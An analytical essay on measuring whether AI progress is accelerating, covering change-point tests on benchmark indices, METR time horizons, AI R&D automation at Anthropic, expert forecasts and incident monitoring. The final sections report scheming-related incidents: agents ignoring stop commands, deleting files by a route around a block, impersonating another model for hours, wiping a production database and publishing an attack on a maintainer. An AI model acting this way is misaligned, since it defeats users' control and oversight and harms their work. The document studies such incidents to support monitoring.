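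The alarm would have correctly indicated the direction of the change but overstated its size. A line from GPT-4 Turbo to o1 rises at 22 points a year, nearly 50% faster than the 15 points a year that Epoch later found. Extending that line to August 2025 would have given a top score of about 157, but the best model, GPT-5, scored 150.

Nobody could have run this calculation in 2024, because the index didn't exist. Epoch's table of scores for the finding includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, about 19 months after the break. The old rate of 8 points a year also depends partly on hindsight, since the fit that produced it took into account where the old trend ended. That rate rests on little data as well, because although Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

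Past scores also change whenever Epoch refits the index with new models and benchmarks. GPT-4's score was 125.8 in an earlier edition and is 122 in the edition that Globaia charts. The difference equals nearly half a year of progress at the old rate. A fair test of an alarm would have to use only the scores available at the time, which requires saving each edition.

The estimated date of the break also depends on how analysts model it. Epoch AI's acceleration analysis puts the break in April 2024, while its separate trend for reasoning models starts in September 2024. That trend rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch acknowledges that its paper on the method considered only a single breakpoint, though real accelerations might be more gradual.

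A more basic objection is that equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase as the step from 85 to 100. If the same gain adds more points at the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration. But if this effect grows smoothly, it would produce a gradual curve, which does not easily explain a break within a few months. A change in what the benchmarks test could explain such a break. If most new tests reward step-by-step reasoning, models trained to reason will lead other models by more on the index than they do elsewhere.

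An index of this kind can hide a break in a single field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, compared with 167 on software for Claude Fable 5.1. A company worried about hacking would do better to run CUSUM on the hacking tests than on the overall index.

The newest scores raise the same problem as in September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. A rise of 14 points a year from there would give 165 in early September 2026, when Astra scored 166, and about 168 in mid-November, when Globaia's chart has Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. With the same standard deviation as before, the CUSUM is now nearly 4, which is under the stricter limit but well over the looser one. One more score as far above the trend line would put it over both.

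### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agents' results, which can be written as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50% time horizon. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

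The speed at which the horizon doubles depends on the years included:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 129 days | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2023 figure comes from a slightly later edition of the data, which Globaia charts. If progress sped up around 2024, a trend line from 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones and doesn't match the pace of either period. A line that starts in 2024 is closer to the current pace, but it rests on fewer models, and one exceptional release can tilt it. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the 2026 figures, notes that METR raised the possibility of doubling every three to five months in its original report. That estimate was a weak signal because it rested on only six data points, but METR's January 2026 update confirmed it.

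Part of the apparent change of pace came from a change in the test. In that update, METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raises annual growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold without any change in the AI systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. An analyst who joined the old series to the new one could mistake the switch for an acceleration. Analysts can avoid this by running the same models on both sets and fitting each trend within a single set, as METR did.

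Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's series, dated to October 2024. This was smaller and later than the acceleration in Epoch's own index, which also occurred in 2024. The two measures are only partly independent, since both cover many of the same models.

The interval between measurements also limits detection. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why the International AI Safety Report needed an extra update between annual editions. Between January and August 2025, the 50% horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Detecting a change of rate requires at least three measurements, which take two years to collect in an annual report.

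By spring 2026, the existing tasks could barely measure the best models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. When a set contains few long tasks, each one has a large effect on the measured horizon. Suppose it has ten tasks of about 16 hours, and *β* is 1. A model that passes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours, and one that passes six has a horizon of 24 hours. At one doubling every four months, that single extra pass looks like more than two months of progress, so noise of this size could hide a real acceleration.

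METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

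Those results suggest that the pace measured on checkable tasks may not carry over to the rest of a job. Epoch's Kelly Hong reached a similar conclusion in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) by giving six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How much of AI research AI does

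A change of pace would be most serious if AI systems caused it by speeding up the research that produces their successors. Companies have begun to publish indicators of this. Most of these indicators measure the level of AI's contribution to research, but the danger is a change in the rate of progress.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index divides the company's model-building work into 378 kinds of task and rates each month how much of each kind Claude does, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it takes a general request, does most of the task and has a person approve the result. The share of work at that level was under 1% in February 2026. Globaia reports that it was 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% in the months from March to August. No work reached level 5.

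This is a steep rise, but the monthly gains of 2, 9, 2, 8 and 4 percentage points show no clear change of pace. The near-zero start also results partly from counting only tasks above a cut-off, which can hide steady gains as all-or-nothing test scores do.

The share of work that AI leads also does not translate directly into speed. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose that the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. Research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people still have to do the other 74%. If AI assistance also made that remainder go 1.5 times as fast, research would go about twice as fast overall. The index is therefore as compatible with a sustained twofold acceleration as with Anthropic's finding, at that stage, that there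 was none.

One weakness of the ratings is that Claude produces them. Anthropic compared them with staff ratings and found that they matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two employees who rated the same task gave it the same rating only 35% of the time. The AI ratings are thus no more erratic than human ones, but the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" is evidently vague, and the headline figure depends on it.

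The amount of code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa assumes that a line of code does as much as before and is worth as much. If AI agents use twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in what the code does.

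OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The rates for March and October show a large improvement, but two months of data can't show whether it sped up in between.

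Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict METR's curve. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. A rough fit of the curve above to OpenAI's figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, supports part of his case. The fitted 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour in March to somewhat over two hours in October, far below METR's 16 hours. However, it doubles about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The fitted 80% horizon hardly grows, but this result is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes, when the shortest tasks in the data take two hours.

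If Naam is right, agents have become better at completing long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder problems, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents improve.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has sped up

Finding out whether AI is accelerating research requires measuring the rate of progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, which is 1.9 times the old rate (95% interval 1.5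 to 2.8).

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be closer to the truth if Anthropic lagged behind its rivals in 2025 and has been catching up, or too low if rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

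Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are also consistent with Claude Mythos being a single step up while the rate of progress stayed the same. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

A jump and a faster slope are easy to confuse at first. If a score starts rising by 29 points a year instead of 15, after a year it will be 14 points above the old trend. A single jump of 14 points, followed by the old slope, would produce the same gap. Six months later, the gap would still be 14 points after a jump but 21 with the faster slope, and that difference should be detectable with errors of a point or two.

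A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. If the old slope was 15, the new one would be about 24 instead of 29. After six more months, the predictions of the two accounts would differ by only about two points, hardly more than the error in one score.

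The cause is also disputed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. Anthropic's acceleration might be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier. No one attributes OpenAI's break to AI coding agents, which were too weak in 2024 to have caused it.

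METR's evidence doesn't rule out this explanation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can change how it trains models without speeding up that growth. METR also says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its main public evidence for the 80% is the interviews and staff surveys in which Anthropic employees describe dramatic help from AI.

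If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should settle into a straight line at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI research is speeding itself up, the slope should keep rising. The data so far fit both explanations. Globaia explains that if the pace changed once and then held, 2027 would bring roughly two years of progress at the former pace, while one group of forecasters' model of a feedback loop gives four to five years.

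### Companies as their own examiners

Almost all of these measurements depend on the companies being measured. Anthropic and OpenAI choose the tasks, define success and decide when to publish. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has also published the history of its pretraining perplexity, which its leaders have proposed as the measure for shared capability limits. A measure that developers can compute during every training run would suit CUSUM well, because it gives many readings with little noise. Outsiders would still have to trust the developers' readings.

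In an outside review in May, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey about the use of AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also said the argument neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

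Readers have to take much of even METR's November assessment on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the details from competitors, but it doesn't apply to a regulator bound by confidentiality.

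The assessment also came late for an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models. At a doubling time of four months, that delay is almost a full doubling.

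## Forecasts and lists of indicators as early warning

A change-point test compares new scores with the old trend, but analysts can also compare them with what experts expected. If a result arrives years earlier than experts predicted, either progress has sped up or the experts misjudged it. Forecasters can also name in advance the milestones that would change their minds, so that others know what to watch for.

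### Expert forecasts as a baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year panel that regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) for numerical forecasts about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In 18 days, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months.

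The apparent acceleration partly reflects a low forecast. The median expert predicted growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which means one doubling about every seven months. Even one doubling every four months, slower than METR's 89-day estimate for 50% horizons, would give 6.4 hours by then, so the median expert was in effect predicting a slowdown. The 18 days also measure the gap between the survey's opening and METR's publication, not the time developers took to double the horizon.

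Longer-range answers in the same survey imply a sharper slowdown. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from Mythos's level, it would reach eight hours around the end of February 2027. Results could therefore keep exceeding this panel's forecasts even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

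A median also doesn't show how many panelists expected something close to what happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in LEAP's first surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A fair measure of surprise is the probability the panel gave to a result at least as extreme as the actual one by that date.

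A baseline also needs a question whose answer outsiders can check. In LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence, panelists forecast whether most of them will agree that it exists, so the panel's own opinion will decide the answer. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics objected to its framing of a question in which panelists predicted one another's judgments.

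### Faster progress or poor forecasters

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a well-calibrated panel gives a 90% range for next year's best score. If the pace of progress doesn't change, the score will land above the range about 5% of the time. If it would land there 60% of the time after an acceleration, a score above the range is 12 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. An analyst who had put the chance of an acceleration at 10% should raise it to about 57% after seeing such a score.

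If a panel habitually guesses low, scores might land above its range 25% of the time with no change of pace and 75% of the time after an acceleration. The same miss would then raise the analyst's probability of an acceleration from 10% to only 25%. The panel's earlier forecasts show whether it habitually guesses low.

The best record comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, participants gave these probabilities to what happened:

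| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' estimates would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But general improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the four misses are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

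The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected equipment to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So a correction for their underestimates of AI progress wouldn't carry over to other fields.

Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the formula. This suggests saving a trend extrapolation beside every expert forecast as an easy check. If a result exceeds the expert forecast but not the extrapolation, the experts probably forecast poorly, while a result that exceeds both is better evidence that the pace has changed.

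LEAP's panel has continued to underestimate AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Other forecasters did much better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest website recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

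| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

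This group was close on several measures, so its errors deserve more attention than LEAP's. It underestimated hacking ability by 20 points. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which happened. The errors may partly reflect expectations about what companies would publish, since some respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

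A hit rate alone doesn't show whether forecasts were well calibrated. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Full hits make up 48%, so the forecasters were well calibrated if they had given every prediction a 50% chance, but overconfident if they had given each one 90%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by naming five tasks that its author thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. But five tasks at each probability are too few to judge calibration well. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of the 80% tasks happen about a quarter of the time, if the tasks were independent.

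A good record on short-term forecasts also doesn't show whose estimates of distant risks to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

### A virology milestone that came years early

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Both groups then estimated the risk if AI passed certain tests. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

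Most participants expected this result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 achieved it by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the same test, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

Experts had estimated the risk associated with the milestone before anyone knew that a model had reached it, so their own figures now implied five times the original risk. But if a model passes a test earlier than expected, the test may also have been easier than its designers and forecasters thought, or less closely related to the danger. Experts who had known how soon a model would pass might have given a figure below 1.5%.

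Later evidence partly supports this doubt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial in which Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without AI. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in virology or biosecurity. After learning the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028. They thought that risk would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift. The result on a written test had come years earlier than expected, but the laboratory trial gave the forecasters no reason for further alarm.

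METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) applies the same conditional method to automated AI research. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects on society if AI achieved several hypothetical results. Such forecasts record what a result would imply before anyone has a reason to explain it away.

### Canaries

Choosing which milestones to watch is a separate problem. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) observe that surveys that ask experts for dates don't show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They propose looking for "canaries", milestones that make many later advances possible. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

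The method has three steps. Researchers first ask experts what stands between today's AI and some important event, with each expert answering only within their own area of expertise. A machine-learning researcher, for example, would describe the limits of the methods they use every day. The experts then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. Finally, they identify milestones with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks that cannot be bypassed.

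For example, people who run online campaigns to manipulate voters might report that their targets stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Better language ability would remove that obstacle, so experts would map the language skills involved and watch the ones on which most others depend.

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They took the obstacles from interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves. They arrived at three candidate canaries: representing a scene as separate parts that can be recombined, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions.

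None of the three canaries came with a test or a score, so observers could argue indefinitely about whether AI had reached one. Cremer and Whittlestone expected separable representations to underpin mathematical reasoning. AI has since reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, but without an agreed test nobody can tell whether models developed separable representations first or found another route. If they found another route, anyone watching for separable representations would have had no warning.

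The graph also doesn't show how long the next step will take. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that very rapid progress might follow a canary, and suggest adding timescales to later graphs. They would rather watch some false canaries than miss a real one, which makes sense because watching takes little effort. Another drawback is that a good graph could show developers what to build next.

### Grading a scenario against events

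*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, avoids some of this vagueness by giving many indicators a number and a date. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares these predictions with what happened, estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario, and adjusts the group's forecast for later years accordingly.

It found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was well below the prediction, at 74.5% rather than 85%.

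The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. An event the scenario put 24 months ahead would take 37 months at 65% of the pace and 29 months at 84%.

Hindsight affected the grading in other ways. Progress in coding time horizons ran at 1.04 times the scenario's pace if the graders used a central run of their original model, or 0.66 times if they used their published graph, which contained an error. On the prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research, the AI Futures Project told a reader that a later METR study had led it to lower its estimate for early 2025. One of the graders told the blog Second Thoughts that the poor mark came mostly from this lower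 starting level, not from slower growth.

The group disclosed these choices and preferred the less flattering average, but the people who wrote the scenario made them after seeing the results. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for an earlier essay of the same name, partly guards against this by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts.

The graders judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on track, but these were easier to satisfy. One was that AI agents would be impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, which could fit a wide range of outcomes. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a forum copy of the article, pointed out that nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is "aligned" as they would a test score.

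At the scenario's pace, the best 80% coding horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026, which is 35 times the 3.4 hours that LEAP's median expert predicted. If the true figure were 12 hours, it would surprise both LEAP's experts, who expected slower progress, and anyone who had relied on the scenario's faster pace.

### Choosing indicators and acting on them

AI models can improve without triggering even a precise indicator. The AI Futures Project estimates, with wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had carried out a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, someone watching only for much larger runs would have missed that year's improvements in models.

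One way to choose better indicators is to find the assumption that most affects a forecast and measure it directly. Another comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but according to the retrospective, the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% a year to a factor of 243. Cotra had said she was least certain about this number, so it was an obvious one to track.

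Developers can also turn an indicator into a target. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements, and that some people's job is to raise the score. Such work can raise a score without an equal gain in general ability, which produces false alarms. It doesn't always succeed, as the score still fell short of the 88% forecast. A company can also withdraw an indicator. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question was never answered. Companies are less able to withdraw indicators that outsiders measure.

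A list of indicators may need to change as its measures become less useful. The AI Futures Project first built its forecasting model around METR's time horizons, which it expected to become harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. The forecast moved only slightly earlier, but the group felt somewhat more confident in it. Even a good list may give little warning. Early in 2026, the group thought it would be hard to know with high confidence by the end of the year whether the rapid takeoff in its scenario would begin in 2027.

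It is also unclear how far anyone has acted on such lists. OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, but they did so under their own frameworks, and the forecasts may not have influenced them. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments agree on "signposts" in advance and review their plans whenever conditions cross one. If a health ministry had made the virology result a signpost, it would have had to reconsider its plans in 2025, at least five years before most of the surveyed experts expected the result.

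## Finding small incidents in public posts, databases and usage records

Tests and forecasts concern what AI systems could do. To learn what the systems do in use, researchers need records of incidents too small for the law to require anyone to report. They can look for these incidents in the news, on social media and in companies' publications. Developers can also analyse their own usage records, which are the most complete, but outsiders can't check them.

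### Databases of news reports

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, relies heavily on press coverage. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Scams and fraud account for 27, political influence campaigns for 25, and AI agents and cybersecurity for only 11. An incident timeline from MIT, which classifies the database's entries, shows that around half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Journalists are more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than an agent that deletes the wrong folder on a programmer's computer.

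Entries can also arrive late. On 23 February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, and ignored her commands to stop. More than a hundred posts on X described the event within 17 days. The database added the incident in May at the earliest, over two months after it happened. The same batch of entries includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

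Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters of entries as trends. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because reports of fake election videos there led him to search the local press and work backwards. The total was also up from 109 new entries in the previous three months, but part of the increase may reflect how much time the editors had. The database is therefore better for studying how a kind of harm happens than for measuring how often it does.

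The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that automatically processes news articles and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. This share also depends on how much journalists write about other AI topics. If incident coverage rises by half while all AI news doubles, the share falls by a quarter.

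A news-based monitor also counts stories, and one story can cover hundreds of events. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is a single entry that covers more than 300 incidents from July 2026. Its AI-generated explanation lists injury to people among the harms, but Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the project that produced the figure said most of its recorded incidents had caused no significant harm.

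### How the Loss of Control Observatory collects incidents

That project is the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with UK government funding. The observatory searches X for evidence that users have posted, instead of waiting for journalists to report incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and applies it to posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

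They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be covert or misaligned without being both. An agent that openly ignores an order to stop would therefore count.

The search matched only posts that contained a term for AI (such as a model's name), a word or phrase that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The list of search words had over 1,000 entries, mostly variations on 175 basic terms such as "deceive" and "without permission". For example, a post complaining that Claude had deleted files without permission would qualify if it included a screenshot.

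| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

A cheap language model first screened the posts, with instructions to keep any it was unsure about. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when uncertain between two. A post scored 3 if its evidence could just as easily show an ordinary error. It scored 5 if scheming-related behaviour was the more plausible explanation but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in doubt. A score of 9 required unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour.

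No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, which Gomez and colleagues classified as an "alert", the coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Another 29 incidents scored 7, 152 scored 6, and 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. A cut-off of 6 would have removed nearly three quarters of the incidents, reducing the total from 698 to 182.

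Many of the incidents involved coding agents. When one agent was blocked from deleting files, it deleted them by another route. Another failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. In a more damaging case, Claude Code deleted a production system that held two and a half years of students' submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain the more severe cases better than scheming does. These cases are still useful as warnings, because misunderstanding instructions can do as much damage as ignoring them.

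### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts, and the team compared nine language models with the experts' consensus. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

*κ* = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of posts that received score *i* from one rater and *j* from the other, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because it squares the differences between scores, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

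Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. The consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is less erratic than either score alone and so easier to agree with, so the higher figure does not mean that the model was a better judge than the experts. If kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation, a third expert as good as the first two would have scored about 0.76 against their average, so the model did about as well as another expert would have, at least on these posts.

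The 52 posts can't show how many of the 895 were false alarms. The team had chosen them to include known examples of the behaviours, whereas only one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5. If the model wrongly gave that score to one harmless post in 400, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms, or roughly half. Ruling out an error rate that high with 95% confidence would have required testing the model on about 1,200 harmless posts without a single mistake. Having people read a random sample of 100 of the 895 would be easier, and would give the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points. The manual review focused instead on high scores and on behaviours of particular interest.

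Posts can also be faked. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared conversations impossible to doctor, but anyone can edit a screenshot. They accepted screenshots anyway because these can show an agent working outside a chatbot window. They told the scoring model to penalise jokes, promotions and role-play, to judge whether the evidence was plausible, and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. They also checked the background of some incidents. A careful forgery could still pass, so they suggest contacting the people who posted as well. They compare the results to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Not every report there can be verified either, but a sudden cluster is a reason to investigate.

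### Removing duplicates

A single event can produce many posts, so the team merged posts about the same event. One agent's misbehaviour on one day, involving Summer Yue's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, or about an eighth.

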